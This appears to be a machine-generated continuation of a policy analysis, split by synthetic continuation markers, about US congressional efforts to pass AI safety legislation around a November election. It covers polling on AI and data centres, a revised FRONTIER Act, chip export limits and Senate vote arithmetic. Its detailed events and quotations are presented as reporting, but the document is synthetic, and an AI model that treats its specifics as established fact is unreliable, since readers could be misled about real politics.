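Congress also had little time. In September, the House expected to sit for only one more week before the election on 3 November, and the Senate for three. A group of House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so any that the Senate had not passed by January would have to be reintroduced.

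A bill that passed both houses would still have gone to Trump for his signature. He said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules.

His administration was nevertheless reviewing AI models under a framework whose details it had not published. Mother Jones reports that participation was voluntary, but critics called it a de facto licensing regime with standards that could be unclear or inconsistent. More than two dozen advocates asked the White House to publish the details. This suggests that officials can act on a loosely defined danger when they don't have to put the definition to a vote.

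AI companies pressed Congress in different directions. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass a safety law, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection". The company was willing, at least in principle, to accept an imperfect text. Anthropic reportedly objected to a specific power in a specific draft, and a company can best judge how a law would burden it when the proposal is that specific.

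In their reported statements, none of the Senate negotiators named the definition of catastrophe, or uncertainty about AI, as the obstacle. Cruz said only that the parties didn't agree. The House Democrats who wanted to delay the recess came closest. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) quotes them as saying, "Reasonable minds may disagree about precisely how Congress should regulate". The disagreement they acknowledged was over how to regulate, and they were sure that Congress had to act.

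Definitions could still have caused trouble in private. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed aides and lobbyists, and a dispute over "how far to go" may partly be about which dangers to cover. The difference between Cruz's phrase and Klobuchar's suggests that this one was. But a senator who wants few limits on companies also has reason to prefer a short list of dangers, so a narrow definition can result from a political disagreement as well as cause one.

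### What voters were worried about

Polls gave politicians a reason to act on AI but didn't identify which danger to address. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Someone could give that answer out of concern about extinction, jobs, children's chatbots or faked video. The question also didn't have people rank AI against other problems, so it measured their concern but not how much priority they gave the issue.

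In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues attribute a similar finding to NBC. They write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, but that its shape is unclear.

The question covers two subjects at once, so it can't separate fear of catastrophe from annoyance at electricity bills. A large data centre, a building full of computers, can use as much power as a city. A voter who thinks AI may kill everyone and a voter who thinks a new data centre will raise the price of electricity would both say "major factor". The published result would be the same whether 50 of the 56 percentage points came from worries about electricity or from worries about extinction.

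The answer doesn't show which side people were on either. A builder who hoped for work on a data centre could also have called the issue a major factor. To find out what drove the vote, pollsters would have to ask about data centres and AI safety separately, and ask what people wanted the government to do about each.

Local votes on data centres, where Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict construction or operation, were much easier to interpret. People voted yes or no on a particular restriction. They could see the proposed site and ask the utility what it would cost them, and they knew roughly when construction would begin. People worried about losing control of AI had no particular site to object to, and no local vote could prevent it.

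This supports the idea that a well-specified harm is easier to mobilise against, but data centres were also an easier target for other reasons. Much of the cost of a local ban falls on companies from elsewhere, and a developer can usually build in another county. Trump couldn't veto a local measure, and nobody had to persuade China to adopt the same one. A vote to stop all advanced AI development would have had none of these advantages, even if the catastrophe had been equally well specified.

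Congress also moved faster on electricity costs than on the risk of extinction from AI. On 9 November senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. The bill would also change federal permitting, which may be why some senators supported it.

Candidates can try to connect opposition to data centres with concern about AI development. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, won a House seat after campaigning mainly against local data centres. He also called for a pause in AI development, though his victory doesn't show that his voters wanted one. His campaign resembled the strategy of starting with everyday harms that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

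### The position in early December

The election changed the debate about state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws, much as the September coalition had asked. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

The revision replaces one dispute with a smaller one about definitions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state might require two audits a year where the federal law requires one, but give companies longer to report an accident. A court might then have to either compare the laws clause by clause or decide which protects people better overall.

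House Republicans and Democrats also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. After an AI system malfunctions, they plan to consult their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, assess the cause and advise Congress. This could help legislators learn more from the next incident than they did from the one in July, when they relied heavily on what the companies disclosed.

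Limits on AI chip exports gained support quickly after a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage at Nvidia. The Republican Speaker and the House Democratic leader both backed adding them to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Legislators also had several existing chip bills to draw on. Rivalry with China makes other limits on AI harder to agree on, but it helped build support for these.

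Chip controls deal with who leads in AI rather than how safely anyone builds it. By protecting an American lead, they could make it more likely that an American company or the US government monopolises AGI. The leading proposals AP listed on 4 December covered safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency, and some lawmakers also wanted kill switches. These measures address unsafe development but would not directly prevent a monopoly.

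AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill, whether federal law should override state law, or whether the Senate needed a new committee. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for mandatory audits, still saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress because the public was more engaged and states were passing laws. Cruz also hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

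The Democrats will need Republican votes to achieve much. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
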